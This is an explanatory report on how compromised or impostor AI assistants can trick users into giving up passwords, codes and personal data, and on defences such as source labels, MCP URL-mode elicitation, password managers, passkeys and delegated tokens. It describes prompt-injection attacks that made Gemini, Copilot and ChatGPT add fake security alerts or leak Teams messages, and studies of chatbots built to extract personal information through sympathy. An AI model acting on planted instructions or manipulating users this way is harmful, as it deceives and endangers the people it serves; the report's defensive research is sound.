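**Distinct voices** would help users tell Alexa from third-party skills, which share its voice. Major and colleagues suggest one voice for Amazon's functions and another for skills, or a chime when a skill takes over. But the *Jeopardy* skill could play its host's voice, so a malicious skill could presumably play a recording of Alexa's. Users could rely on the voice only if Amazon could stop skills from imitating it, which is harder than keeping them off part of a screen.

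Major and colleagues also suggest a coloured light that skills can't control, which would be harder to fake. They admit that people won't see a light on a speaker in the corner of the room. Alexa's light already had 12 patterns to remember, and a single colour for all outside skills wouldn't distinguish one from another. Earlier researchers had shown that a malicious skill called "Capital Won" could pass for the bank Capital One because the names sound the same. Both skills would use the third-party voice and the same light colour, so the customer still wouldn't know whether the bank was asking for the account details. Major and colleagues propose having Alexa announce the developer's name before a skill first runs, but this would help only if the developer's name didn't sound like the bank's as well.

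## Attackers who speak through the real assistant

A reserved screen area or a verified account can expose an impostor. Neither helps when an attacker has planted text that leads the user's own assistant to ask for the airline password. The message does come from the real assistant, and proof of the assistant's identity doesn't show that an attacker prompted the request.

Some of the checks that catch an impostor mislead the user here. Someone who gets a suspicious phone call can hang up and look in the assistant's app, but the app would show the same request and so seem to confirm it. A protected list of pending requests would contain it too. If the user asks whether the assistant sent the message, the correct answer is yes. Asking whether the request is legitimate may not help either, because the planted text is often still among the material the model uses to write its answer. The user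 would have to check with the airline, and few people would think to do that just after handing the job to an assistant.

Li and colleagues call this *agent-mediated deception*. They argue that people who have delegated a task stop considering whether it is safe and focus on whether it is done.

### Summaries that carried a phishing message

Researchers have demonstrated the problem in products from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw that a researcher reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's reward programme for people who find security holes in AI products. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email that contains hidden text. When the recipient asks Gemini for a summary, the hidden text makes Gemini add a warning at the end that the recipient's Gmail password has been compromised, with a phone number to call. The email needs no link or attachment,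 so a spam filter has little to detect. Similar attacks on Gemini first became public in 2024, and Google had already published countermeasures, but this one still worked in July 2025. Google said that nobody had yet used the trick in a real attack, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*.

Microsoft's Copilot had a similar flaw. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, by the security company Permiso, reports tests from early 2026 in which text planted in an email made Copilot end a normal summary with an "Action Required" notice about a sign-in from an unrecognised device, followed by a link. Permiso tested three ways of summarising an email: a button in Outlook, a chat panel in Outlook, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. The Outlook versions often refused or ignored the planted text, while the Teams version was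 the most likely to include it. Users have no reason to expect this difference, because all three are called Copilot.

In some of Permiso's tests, Copilot also looked up the user's recent Teams messages and put their content into the attacker's link. Clicking the link could have sent those messages to the attacker, even if the user typed nothing on the page that opened. Permiso reported the flaw on 23 January, Microsoft reproduced it within a week, and the last fix reached users by 11 March.

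Two months later Permiso disclosed a third case, described in eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026). The attacker's text was in a web page and could appear inside ChatGPT when a user asked for a summary of the page.

All three are demonstrations, and none of the reports identifies a victim. Permiso sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such flaws, but Microsoft confirmed the Copilot flaw, so there is little doubt that it existed. Permiso also argues that users distrust a security alert in an email but trust the same alert in Copilot's summary panel. That is plausible but less certain, because Permiso tested the software and not its users.

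### How often people notice

Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform on which people do office and everyday tasks with an assistant that an attack has already compromised. They recruited 303 participants through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers. Most were young, 89% had a degree, 39% worked in IT or another technical job, and about half used a language model every day. Each participant did three of the nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes, and a tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the work.

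| Task | What the attack did |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Put an odd foreign spelling in a letter |
| Choose the best job candidate | Exaggerated one candidate's qualifications |
| Write a medical report | Gave a patient a falsely high depression score |
| Assess a job applicant's code | Distorted the assessment |
| Answer a question with sources | Turned off web search and made the assistant invent sources |
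| Get advice on adding a software package | Recommended a malicious package |
| Book a health appointment and a flight | Copied private health details into the flight booking |
| Deal with emails | Sent personal information to the attacker and deleted the evidence |
| Compare ways to travel | Added $10 to a competitor's fare |

Li and colleagues also compared three kinds of warning. One group saw a single notice at the start, another saw a small icon and reminder beside every answer, and the third got a dialog that interrupted them when the assistant produced something suspicious. Afterwards, they asked participants whether anything in the assistant's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

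| Warning | Noticed something | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Constant reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

These figures are high estimates, because "unsure" counted as noticing. Every task contained an attack, so nobody knows how many people would have answered "unsure" when nothing was wrong. Only 2.7% of those who saw the one-time notice could also correctly describe what had gone wrong, compared with 17.2% of those who got the alert. The alert interrupted the task and people had to acknowledge it, but three quarters of the answers in that group were that nothing had seemed unusual.

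The group sizes are unclear. Li and colleagues describe three nearly equal groups of about 100, but their results tables list 183, 60 and 60 people. The numbers in the tables are probably right, since only they produce the reported overall noticing rate of 14.1%. If so, only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so the results for single tasks are rough.

With that caution, the alert seems to have helped most where people could easily check the work. Noticing rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for the web search, but only from 7.9% to 15% for the travel comparison and from 9.3% to 15% for the emails. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should both interrupt people and make checking easy. The flight booking is more like the travel comparison, because a user who sees a warning about the fare has to look it up elsewhere, which is the task they gave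 the assistant.

People who missed the attack but saw reminders or alerts often trusted AI systems more afterward, because they took the warnings as evidence of a careful product. In the alert group, those who noticed nothing rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, while those who noticed an attack rated it 3.96. A company that judged its alerts by customer satisfaction would therefore overestimate how well they work.

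About three quarters of participants had said that they often or always double-checked an AI's work, but they noticed attacks no more often than the rest (both about 8%). Participants who distrusted a particular piece of output noticed 23% of attacks, compared with 7% for those who trusted it. However, the researchers asked about trust after the task, so participants may have distrusted the output only because they had already spotted a fault.

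Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox", in which technical knowledge makes people easier to deceive. Expertise didn't protect people in their study, but the evidence that it harmed them is weaker. The professionals did slightly worse with every kind of warning, but the gaps were about three or four percentage points and the groups were small. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate also noticed less often than those without one (4.6% against 10.7%), a statistically significant difference.

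The assistant did not ask the user for a password or a code in any of the nine tasks, which is the study's biggest limitation for this report. Most of the tasks tested whether people noticed a manipulated result, such as a wrong ranking or price, which can look entirely normal. A request for a password is easier to see, and someone who knows that their assistant never makes such requests could refuse it without investigating. People might therefore refuse to give up secrets more often than they noticed manipulated results. The study is good evidence that people rarely check an assistant's work, but weaker evidence of how many would give it their airline password.

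Li and colleagues suggest using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator" in which people can fall for an attack safely. More than 90% of the participants in the reminder and alert groups who noticed an attack said they would be more careful in future. But they stated this intention minutes after the experiment, and the phishing training at the hospital is a reason to wait until someone measures what people do a month later.

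### Why a sympathetic chatbot met so little resistance

A compromised assistant can also converse with its user, and the manner of the conversation affects what people reveal. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, ran a randomised trial of this with 502 people. Each person chatted with one of 12 chatbots on any topic they liked, believing that the researchers wanted to know about their experience of using it. The 12 combined three openly available language models with four styles:

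- An ordinary chatbot had no instructions to collect anything.
- A direct one asked for personal information at every turn.
- A benefit-first one answered the user's question and then asked.
- A sympathetic one also responded to the user's feelings, told short stories about other people's experiences, and promised confidentiality.

All three collecting styles obtained significantly more personal information than the ordinary chatbot, which is unsurprising because the ordinary one rarely asked for any. A more useful comparison is with an optional web form that the researchers offered, which promised a more personal chat in return for people's details. Of the people offered the form, 24% filled in at least something, while more than 90% of those who talked to a collecting chatbot disclosed something.

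The direct and benefit-first chatbots collected the most information, in about equal amounts. The sympathetic one collected less, although it asked about as often. People rated it the least risky of the three, trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot, and found its questions as relevant and justified as the ordinary chatbot's. No one who used it reported feeling uncomfortable, while discomfort appeared in 33.6% of the conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the benefit-first one. One user of the direct version wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated".

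The sympathetic chatbot probably also collected more accurate information. Zhan and colleagues compared what some participants had told the chatbot with their Prolific records and confirmed that 40 had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or benefit-first chatbot and only four to the sympathetic one. Counting disclosures therefore makes the direct and benefit-first chatbots look more effective than they were.

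The conversations suggest that sympathy worked partly because people judged the risk of a question largely by whether it seemed out of place. One participant asked the benefit-first chatbot for help with changing jobs, and it asked for their name and age. The participant had expected questions about their skills, and had to repeat the original question to get any advice. The sympathetic chatbot's questions usually followed from what the person had just said, so answering felt like continuing the conversation. Good manners also played a part, since most people feel they should offer something back when someone listens, sympathises and shares a story. The exchange never looked like data collection, so there was no obvious moment to decide whether to take part in it.

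The trial can't show which feature mattered most, because the sympathetic chatbot used them all together. A few people found its stories artificial or "inauthentic", but nobody complained about its supportive tone.

When an assistant is already working on a task, an attacker can easily make a planted request seem relevant. If the user is booking a flight, for example, the attacker can ask for the airline password without first steering the conversation toward it. Many assistants are also warm and helpful by default, so a planted request would come in a tone that the user already associates with help.

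The chatbots in the trial, though, were meant to collect information from the start, whereas an outsider who plants text may get only a sentence or two into a long conversation. The most common disclosures were age, hobbies and country, which people often tell strangers. Zhan and colleagues did not test requests for passwords, and a person who readily names their hobbies may well refuse to give a password. On the other hand, the largest model in the trial, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, collected more than the two small ones without seeming riskier, and current assistants converse much better than it did.

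### Would better models be enough?

If the assistant ignored planted instructions, the user would never see the attacker's request. Developers train their models to ignore such instructions and publish the results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. The 2026 figures show rapid progress.

VentureBeat reports the February results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August results for its three GPT-5.6 models, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports those for Anthropic's later Opus 5.

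| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | Instructions hidden in outside material | 2.9% to 3.8% |
| Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
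| Opus 5 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The rows come from different tests, so their results can't be ranked against each other. But Gray Swan's test gives one fair comparison, in which the earlier Opus 4.8 let through 5.5% and Opus 5 let through 2.0%. Both companies have released stronger models since.

These numbers are a good reason to work on the model first. Even with an interrupting alert, the people in HAT-Lab noticed something in only a quarter of the tasks. A model that resists 97% of attacks protects users from those attacks before they have to notice anything.

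The case for relying on the model alone is weaker. The Opus 4.6 results varied greatly with the setting, as Copilot's did between Outlook and Teams, so a good score for a browser doesn't carry over to an email summary. Attacks also succeeded more often with repeated attempts. An attacker can try different wordings on their own account with the same product until one works, without the victim seeing the failures. TechRepublic notes that the GPT-5.6 percentages are shares of test attacks, not the probability of a real breach.

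Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, it would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers don't choose their attacks at random, either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions about its alignment tests that the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". According to The Decoder, OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

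An attack that rarely works can still reach many people if it is sent widely enough. Suppose an attacker emails 100,000 people who have their assistants summarise the message, and only one summary in a thousand includes the false alert. A hundred people would see it, in a window where they had probably never been misled before.

Resistance to injection doesn't prevent every kind of deception. Suppose the page of airfares falsely states, in plain view, that customers must confirm their airline password at a certain site to hold the price. The statement contains no instruction to the assistant, so a model that ignored every planted command could still report it, because the user asked for what the page says. To protect the user, the model has to recognise the statement as a likely scam or at least make clear who made it. Models will probably get better at recognising scams. The interface can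 also help by showing the source of the statement, even when the model has been fooled.

### Showing where a request came from

**Source labels.** Li and colleagues recommend giving users evidence of where the assistant's output came from, and Figueroa suggests a "Why was this line added?" feature that would reveal hidden text. A source label could do more than a general warning such as "Be careful, AI can make mistakes", which applies equally to every sentence. If a Google security alert were labelled "from an email by an unknown sender", the user could see that it was fake without investigating. This fits the HAT-Lab result that alerts worked best where checking was easy. Neither Li and colleagues nor Figueroa reports testing such labels on users.

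It is hard to label the source of a request accurately. When an outside tool sends a request through MCP, the host application can identify the tool. But when the model writes the request after reading an email, two web pages and some reviews, the host can identify what the model read but not which part led to the request. Asking the model doesn't solve this, because the text that led to the request could also make the model misstate its source.

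The host could still attach a cruder label that doesn't depend on the model, such as "The assistant read three outside pages before asking this", with links to them. This would be accurate, but it would appear on nearly every request and users would soon ignore it. Naming the website can also mislead users. If the attacker planted the text in a customer review on the airline's own site, a label with the airline's name would make the request look more trustworthy. A useful label has to distinguish the site's owner from other people who can write there, which the host can't always do.

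The demonstrations were convincing because the attacker's words appeared in the assistant's layout, with a warning symbol and a neatly formatted link. The host application can prevent some of this by showing outside text as a quotation, removing its formatting, and not turning its links into buttons. Figueroa recommends separating the assistant's text from quoted material in this way. The host can also reserve part of the window for security alerts and prevent the model from writing there, so that any alert inside a summary is fake.

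A summary that quoted everything would be no shorter than the original. A reasonable compromise would be for the assistant to paraphrase information but quote any request for the user to act. It could write "The hotel confirms your dates" in its own words, but it would show "Call this number about your password" as a quotation under the sender's name. An attacker would try to make the model misclassify requests, so a separate check outside the model should look for any it has missed.

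Figueroa proposes a filter that scans the finished summary for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent language about security. If the filter deleted everything it found, it would also delete the phone number from a genuine hotel confirmation and the warning from a real bank. Putting such passages in quotation frames would do less harm than deleting them.

Figueroa also advises removing invisible text from an email before the model reads it. This takes little effort and is sensible, because the assistant then reads roughly the same email as the user. It would have stopped the Gemini demonstration, but it can't stop an attacker who writes the false alert in visible text and relies on the summary to make it look official.

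The strictest rule would bar an assistant from passing on any request for a password or code, whoever it comes from. The host would block the message or replace it with a notice that an outside source had asked for a secret. Unlike a label, this doesn't require the user to notice or judge anything. It would also block few legitimate logins, because a host with a protected sign-in form can open that form itself when a task needs one. The host's fixed code has to enforce the rule, since planted text could persuade the model to make an exception.

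A filter that checked only for the word "password" would be easy to get round. The false Gemini alert mentioned a password, but instead of a request for it, the alert contained an instruction to call a phone number. The person who answered would have carried out the rest of the attack. The Copilot alert contained a link. The rule therefore has to cover instructions to call a number or open a page about account security. The host could instead direct the user to the company's own app or to an address it already had on file.

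Personal information is harder to protect with a rule. A password or a six-digit code is recognisable as a secret, but a home town or the name of a first pet comes up in ordinary conversation and can also answer a bank's security question. An assistant that refused to discuss personal details couldn't do many tasks, such as booking a flight, which requires a full name and a date of birth. The host can check where these details go and keep them from sites the task doesn't need, but it can't easily tell whether a friendly question about the user's childhood pet originated with the assistant or with an attacker.

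## Requests for passwords, codes and other secrets

The most useful rule for protecting the airline password is that an assistant never asks for a secret in the conversation. In the help page for its cloud browser, OpenAI gives users the matching instruction never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the chat. A user who follows the rule doesn't have to work out who wrote a message, because any request to type the password into the chat reveals the attack. The rule works against both a fake copy of the assistant's window and a planted request that the real assistant passes on.

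Judging each sender is much harder, because the attacker supplies most of the evidence. The user would have to recognise the window, know whether the airline needs a password at this point, and weigh an excuse tailored to the task. Even one exception to the rule would mean that users have to make these judgements again. If the assistant may ask for a code in the chat when the sign-in form is broken, an attacker will say that it is. Genuine requests under the exception would also teach users that such requests are normal, as the airline's texted codes do.

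The rule that an assistant never asks for passwords is hard to keep, mainly because websites still require them. OpenAI's cloud browser was at first as strict as possible. In July 2026, OpenAI stated that it accepted no credentials and that a task would stop if a site required a sign-in. That was safe, but it ruled out any task that involved signing in to an account, such as one with an airline. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August. Before then, users could treat any password request as fake. ChatGPT now asks for passwords through the form, though not in the conversation, so users have to tell the genuine form from an imitation.

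### How MCP moved secrets out of the chat

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) went through a similar change. In MCP, a server's question to the user is called *elicitation*. When elicitation was introduced in June 2025, the protocol forbade servers to use it for sensitive information. The specification didn't define "sensitive", and it gave servers no other standard way to ask for something like an API key, which is a long password that one program uses to get into another.

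A month later, Barbettini and Dawson (2025) proposed a remedy in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*. They argued that servers without a proper way to request credentials would resort to workarounds, such as asking for API keys in an ordinary form. They don't count how many servers did so, but the argument is plausible given how many servers need credentials. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed them.

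The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol adopted URL mode, which sends the user to a web page outside the client. It kept the ban on requesting sensitive information through forms but narrowed it to secrets that grant access or authorise transactions, so a server may still use a form to ask for a name or an email address. It also requires clients to show which server is asking, which the June version only recommended.

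The current version, dated 28 July 2026, keeps both modes and changes how the messages travel. A server may now ask the user something only while it is handling a request from the client. Model Context Protocol (2026) presents this as a guarantee that no question arrives out of nowhere. This slightly overstates the protection, because the request may have come from the assistant and not from the user. If planted text led the assistant to call the tool, the question will still surprise the user.

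Suppose the flight booking goes through a travel company's MCP server, which needs access to the user's airline account. The exchange then goes like this:

1. The client calls the server's booking tool.
2. The server replies that input is missing. The reply contains the address of a web page and a message explaining the reason. It can also contain a piece of text in which the server records what it was doing and for whom. The address must not include personal information or log anyone in by itself, since a malicious client could use such a link to impersonate the user.
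3. The client shows the server's name and the full address, and asks for consent to open it. It should highlight the domain and warn about suspicious addresses, such as those that use look-alike characters. It must not load the page in advance, even for a preview.
4. If the user agrees, the client opens the page in a browser view whose contents neither the client nor the model can inspect. Apple gives iPhone developers two ways to show a web page inside an app, and the specification approves of one and rejects the other for this reason.
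5. The client repeats its original call and reports that the user accepted. This means only that the user agreed to open the page.
6. The server checks who opened the page, and the user signs in or types the secret there.
7. The server returns the finished result, or replies again that input is missing.

Under the November version, the server could also send a notice when the user had finished. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the July version dropped this notice because the client now gets the outcome by repeating its call.

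**Who sees the secret** depends on whose page the user types it into. The travel company may show its own form and then receive and store the airline password. Or it may send the user to the airline's sign-in page, and the airline then gives the travel company a token, a string of characters that grants limited access. MCP allows both arrangements, and both keep the password from the client and the model. The airline's page is clearly better for the user, because the travel company never gets the password.

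The identity check in step 6 prevents an attack that the user could hardly detect, because every address involved is correct. An attacker who also has an account with the travel company starts to connect an airline account, receives the link and sends it to the victim. The victim follows it to the travel company's real page and then to the airline's real site, and signs in there. Without the check, the travel company then attaches the victim's airline access to the attacker's account.

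The Model Context Protocol therefore requires the server to verify that the person who finishes the process is the one who started it. For example, the link can first open a page on the travel company's site that checks which account is signed in on that browser. If it isn't the account that was using the client, the process stops. Software makes this decision instead of the user, but the user can't see whether a particular server has implemented the check.

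The user still has to decide whether the travel company should have access to the airline account and whether the highlighted domain is correct. If a dishonest server supplies the address of a look-alike page, the client will display that address accurately, but the user may not notice the wrong domain, just as a user may not notice the rival university's name on Bumpy's monitor.

Forms remain the main weakness, partly because a dishonest server can ignore the ban on using them to request secrets. An honest server may also face a client that supports only forms, because MCP requires clients to support at least one mode, not all of them. Agent Client Protocol, a related standard for connecting an agent to the application its user sees, is stricter. If the application can't open a web page for a secret, the agent must not fall back to a form and must either find another safe method or let the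 task fail.

The user may not even see the form. According to the documentation of MCP's Python toolkit, by Model Context Protocol, a client that is itself an agent may generate an answer without asking anyone. This is convenient for a seat preference, but if the user typed the airline password into the chat an hour ago, the model may still have it in its context and could give it to a server that requests it. Users therefore have good reason to keep secrets out of the conversation, even when the assistant is genuine and they fully trust it.

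### Taking over the browser

An assistant with its own browser can pause and let the user sign in. ChatGPT agent did this with its screenshots turned off, then continued in the signed-in account after the user handed back control. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, ChatGPT Work has since replaced that product.

The cloud browser still lets the user take over when a task gets stuck, and ChatGPT will provide a link for this on request. Ordinary sign-ins use the form that Notebookcheck describes. OpenAI promises not to store the password entered in the form or show it to the model, but users have to trust the company on this because nothing on the screen could confirm it.

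The user's main job is to check the site, because the assistant chose it. *LoginTrap* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that browse the web, points out that the agent must first decide whether the task requires a login at all, and that an attacker can make an unnecessary login look like the next step. The user should therefore also consider whether the task requires a login. Comparing fares rarely requires an account, so a request to sign in at that stage is suspicious even if the address looks right.

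Software gives users less help with checking the address here than it would on their own computer. The cloud browser doesn't use the passwords saved in the user's browser, so a missing suggestion isn't a sign that the site is wrong. Notebookcheck says that the sign-in form supports password managers, but the manager would presumably be filling in a form that belongs to ChatGPT, not the airline. If so, its usual comparison of addresses wouldn't protect the user, who would have to rely on OpenAI's separate phishing check and the preview of the page.

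The user also stays signed in after the task ends. At sign-in, the airline's site stores a cookie in the cloud browser, a small file that lets the site recognise the browser next time. Notebookcheck points out that anyone with this cookie can enter the account without the password or the second factor. The cookie stays there until it expires or the user clears it in ChatGPT's settings, where cookies can be cleared for a single site. Someone who books one flight a year should probably clear it. For a weekly flyer, clearing it each time means more sign-in requests, which an attacker can imitate.

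### Letting a password manager fill the field

With a password manager, the user can avoid typing passwords and comparing addresses. 1Password describes an integration that lets Anthropic's assistant Claude use logins stored in the 1Password app. The user first pairs the two programs. 1Password gets the digital signature of the program requesting access from the operating system, and accepts the program only if Anthropic published it and it appears on 1Password's list of partners. Each new Claude session then gets its own keys, so one session can't use logins that the user released to another.

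When Claude reaches an airline's sign-in page, it tells 1Password which site it is trying to sign in to and can add a short reason. 1Password treats both as untrusted. It uses them to search for matching logins and displays them as plain text, so text planted by an attacker can't appear as a button or a copy of 1Password's own window. The user approves or refuses the request in the 1Password app.

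1Password's browser extension then fills in the password, but only if the page's address matches the one saved with the login. Claude stops reading the page while this happens. The extension submits the form itself, and if that fails, it clears the password field before Claude reads the page again.

The comparison of addresses matters more than the approval. If planted text leads Claude to a look-alike site and the user approves without thinking, the extension still won't fill in the real airline's password. But users can remove this protection by accident, because 1Password advises them to edit the saved address to match the sign-in page when the right login isn't suggested. That is reasonable if the airline has moved its login page. On a look-alike page, however, the login is missing because the protection worked, and editing the address removes it.

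The integration can also fill in one-time codes that 1Password generates, but not codes that the airline sends by text message. The password is briefly present in the page. According to *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025), the manager writes the password into the page before the browser sends it to the site. 1Password lists scripts running on the destination page among its accepted risks. It also makes no promises about what Claude does once it is inside the account.

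### When the asking program is hard to identify

A browser can tell a password manager which site it is connected to. Outside the browser, the manager has to identify another program on the computer, which can be much harder. *Vault Raider*, a 2026 paper by Infantino, Ali and colleagues for the NDSS security conference, tested how five password managers that also fill in passwords for desktop apps recognise the app that is asking.

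| Manager | On a Mac | On Windows |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password, main filling feature | Digital signature, developer and app identifier | Not offered in this form |
| 1Password, Quick Access search window | No check of the receiving app | No check of the receiving app |
| Keeper | The app's display name | The window's title |
| KeePassXC | The app's display name | The window's title |
| LastPass | Not tested | The window's title |
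| MacPass | The window's title | Not available |

Most of these checks relied on a display name or window title, which any program can change for itself. The researchers wrote a malicious app that posed as trusted ones, and it obtained passwords from all five managers. On a Mac, it took an average of 11 seconds to get a username and password from 1Password, and about four more to get a one-time code, which usually stays valid for at least 30 seconds. 1Password's careful checks on the Mac didn't prevent this because they didn't apply to the Quick Access window, which the app used.

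The app also simulated the user's key presses, and the managers accepted them as if a person had made them. It could hide most of what was happening on Macs and Windows, but the managers' windows stayed visible on Linux.

The attack works only if the user has already installed the malicious app and, on a Mac, granted it the Accessibility permission, which lets one app operate others. Infantino and colleagues found that about 20 of 100 popular free Mac apps ask for this permission, so many people are probably used to granting it. The makers of all five password managers acknowledged the findings, and Keeper and MacPass began working on fixes. 1Password replied that it was "really restricted by the platform" in the defenses it could build.

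A password manager has to verify the identity of any program that requests passwords, including a desktop AI assistant. 1Password's integration with Claude relies on the operating system's signature check to do this. Windows had no comparable check for password managers to use, which may be one reason the integration works only on Macs. 1Password acknowledges that, even on Macs, malicious software running under the user's account could interfere.

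An assistant that operates the whole desktop also uses simulated key presses, so it might approve its own request. Infantino and colleagues built prototypes for Mac and Windows that detect simulated key presses and warn the user. Requiring a fingerprint scan or the press of a button wired to a protected chip, as on Apple's devices, would be stronger because the assistant can't physically do either.

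### Replacing the secret

With a passkey, the user no longer has to judge whether a page belongs to the airline, as they do before typing a password. The airline's site sends a fresh random number, called a challenge, and the browser adds the name of the site it is actually connected to. The user's device looks for a key it made for that site, asks for a fingerprint or PIN, and signs the challenge. The airline checks the signature against a public key it has on file.

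If a look-alike page forwards the real airline's passkey challenge, the browser adds the look-alike's name, the device finds no key for that name, and the sign-in fails. A convincing excuse doesn't help the attacker, because the user has nothing to type or read out. Infantino and colleagues note that their attacks don't directly apply to passkeys, since no password enters a form.

But passkeys suit people better than assistants. Each use requires a gesture from the user, so an assistant working overnight has to wait for the user. Claude's integration with 1Password doesn't support passkeys yet. And if the airline keeps a password as a fallback, an attacker can still ask for the password.

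For unattended work, a *delegated token* is the more natural replacement for a password. The user signs in at the airline, preferably with a passkey, and the airline issues the assistant a token that covers certain actions for a limited time. The usual standard for this is OAuth, which many websites already use for their "connect your account" buttons. The assistant never has the password, and the user can cancel the token without changing the password.

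Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it. Ganesan proposes combining tokens with the properties of passkeys. A separate program holds the keys in secure hardware, and each key works with only one service. The software that runs the model takes the service's name from the live connection, so planted text can't make the model name a different one. The user's own passkey signs a *mandate* that lists the services the assistant may use, the actions it may take, and when the permission ends. The same passkey can also approve a single action. The resulting tokens work only with the hardware key, so a stolen copy is useless without it.

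Ganesan has not yet built the full system, and designed it mainly for programming agents. Current practice is far from his design. In the analysis of MCP servers that he cites, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the handling of secrets in agent systems as ad hoc. The July version of MCP goes some way toward Ganesan's design. A client must never reuse its credentials with a different sign-in service, and when a sign-in reply includes the name of the service that issued it, the client must check that name before continuing. Software does this check for the user, as it does with passkeys.

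Users must still decide who receives a token. One of SquareX's fake sidebars sent people to a site that asked for broad access to their Google accounts without needing their passwords. The assistant can also misuse a token if it follows planted instructions.

For the airline password in the flight booking, the routes compare as follows:

| Route | What the user must check | Who sees the password | Which attack remains |
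|---|---|---|---|
| Typing it into the chat | Who is asking, and why | The application, the company behind it, the model and perhaps its tools | Any convincing request |
| URL mode with the travel company's form | The page's address, and whether the travel company should have the password | The travel company | A look-alike page, or a dishonest travel company |
| URL mode with the airline's sign-in page | The airline's address and the access the travel company wants | The airline | A look-alike page, or a link meant for someone else's account if the server skips its identity check |
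| Browser takeover or sign-in form | That the form or takeover link is genuine, and that the site is the airline's | The airline and the remote browser, but not the model | A fake form or link, or misuse of the session that stays open |
| Password manager | That the request fits the task | The manager, the airline and scripts on its page | Malicious software on the computer, or a malicious script on the airline's page |
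| Passkey | Whether to sign in now | Nobody, as there is no password | A request for the fallback password, if the airline keeps one |
| Delegated token | Which program gets access, and to what | The airline, or nobody if the user signs in with a passkey | Approval of an attacker's program, or planted text that misuses the permission |

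## Requests for decisions: showing the action that will run

With a delegated token, the assistant can book the flight without having the airline password, but the user still has to decide whether to pay the 412 euros. The approval text the assistant writes can be false, even when it appears in the assistant's real window.

Designers can use two techniques, both older than AI assistants, to make the text the user sees match the action that runs. With *trusted rendering*, code outside the assistant's control generates the approval card (the screen where the user approves or refuses) from the action itself. *Effect binding* then makes the approval valid only for that action.

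### What you see is what you sign

To make a digital signature, a device uses a secret key to run a calculation over the exact bytes of a file. People can't read bytes, so they rely on a program to display the file as a page. If the page differs from the file, the signature is still valid, but it covers something the signer never read. Security engineers call the requirement that the two match *what you see is what you sign*. *A Framework for Secure Digital Administration* (2019), a design for signing official documents electronically, therefore requires the signing device to display documents in a "reliable and trustworthy" way.

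*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) notes that attacks on signed documents have repeatedly broken this requirement. Banks and makers of hardware wallets (small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys) meet it with a trusted display that gets the transaction details directly from a secure chip, so malware on the user's computer can't change what the display shows.

People may misjudge what a display shows even when it is accurate. *Digital Dotted Lines* (2024) reports tests of a prototype for signing documents with an identity wallet, an app that holds a person's official details. Participants trusted signatures even when the signer had used irrelevant personal data, and they tended to take checkmarks and the word "valid" to mean "trustworthy".

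### Tying a payment to its amount and payee

European payment law has a similar requirement. For most online payments, the provider must apply strong customer authentication, meaning at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires this authentication to link a remote payment to a specific amount and payee, because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud. It doesn't prescribe a particular technology.

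The regulation's chapter on *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires the provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that approves the payment must be specific to both, and any change to either makes the code invalid. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering.

For the flight, the user's bank would show 412 euros and the airline's name, and the resulting code would not work for 612 euros or for another recipient. The sign-in code that the airline texts is not tied to an amount or recipient.

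The rule covers only the amount and the payee, though, so a code linked to 412 euros and the airline would also work for a flight on the wrong day or in the wrong name. The rule also does little for approvals that are too long to read. When a business pays many recipients in one batch, the code has to be specific to the total and to all the payees, and someone who asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) about this noted that a batch might contain thousands of account numbers.

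The EU is revising its payment law. Berryman reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. Parliament still has to hold its second reading, so the text isn't law yet. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, the new regulation's measures will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication.

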